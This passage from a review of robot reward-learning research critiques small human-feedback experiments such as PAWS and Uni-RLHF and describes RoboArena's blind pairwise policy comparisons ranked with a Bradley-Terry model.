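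The human tests from 2026 are about the same size or smaller. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, call the shortage alarming and cite the earlier review. Their own study had eight participants, who each gave 100 ratings for one or both of two simulated robots and chose how many grades to use, from 4 to 12. Despite these differences, the new method clearly beat that of White and colleagues.

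Participants in this study often gave different grades to clips with similar returns. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people care about things the built-in reward leaves out, though inconsistent grading could produce the same pattern. If their interpretation is right, their test has the circularity problem, because they still scored the trained policies by the built-in reward.

For *PAWS*, ten people who weren't authors each compared 50 pairs of clips for two tasks, in which a robot arm presses a button or opens a door, and they couldn't mark a tie. Each of the ten training runs used one person's labels, so the spread between runs reflects differences between people as well as random variation in training. The spread between Uni-RLHF's three runs doesn't reflect differences between people.

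| Method, with human labels | Button pressed | Door opened |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 44.7% | 73.6% |
| Three older preference methods | 47.5–53.2% | 54.8–64.0% |
| *PAWS*, simple network | 56.2% | 86.0% |
| *PAWS*, transformer | 57.2% | 82.2% |

The door results show why a test should include plain imitation. Without it, a success rate of 64% might look like proof that the labels work. On the button task, *PAWS* had the highest average, but only its lead over imitation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

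Taranovic and colleagues describe the human results as in line with those from synthetic labels. The methods rank in roughly the same order, but the success rates aren't comparable. With 50 synthetic comparisons, plain imitation pressed the button 69% of the time and opened the door 48% of the time. Both rates differ by about 25 points from those in the human experiment, so something other than the new method's use of the labels must have changed between the two experiments.

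Ten annotators is also a small number for comparing methods. If two methods were equally good, one of them would still do better for at least eight of the ten annotators 11% of the time. The whole *PAWS* collection was only 1,000 answers, which would take a little over two hours to label at 8 seconds each. Offline tests with a hundred people would cost a few hundred dollars in wages, so expense can't be the main reason they are rare. Taranovic and colleagues name larger and noisier human feedback as an important next step.

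### Blind comparisons on real robots

Real robots have no built-in score, and few laboratories can test a policy in more than one or two rooms. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads the fourth test over seven academic institutions that own the same kind of robot arm. An evaluator chooses a task and a scene, runs two policies without knowing which is which, and says which did better. The project collected 612 such comparisons for seven general-purpose policies, which follow instructions for many different tasks.

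Seven policies make 21 pairs, so each pair gets about 29 comparisons if the evaluators spread them evenly. The result for one pair, taken alone, would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Fitting one model to all the answers makes better use of them. A Bradley-Terry model can do this by giving each policy a single strength, which takes the place of a clip's return. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A's strength is one point above B's and B's is one point above C's. The model then predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

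This works only if a policy's strength is roughly the same across tasks. A policy that is good at folding cloth and bad at stacking cups has no single strength, so its rank depends on which tasks the evaluators choose. Atreya and colleagues report that their approach nevertheless ranked the policies more accurately than conventional testing at one site.

The evaluators in *RoboArena* work in robotics laboratories, so its results don't show what a wider public would prefer. But a crowdsourcing project could use the same design in simulation, where a new group of workers would compare policies trained on the crowd's labels with policies trained on scripted labels. Uni-RLHF's recordings and labels are public. Comparing each pair of policies on the 20-second walking runs would take about 1.3 hours of viewing.
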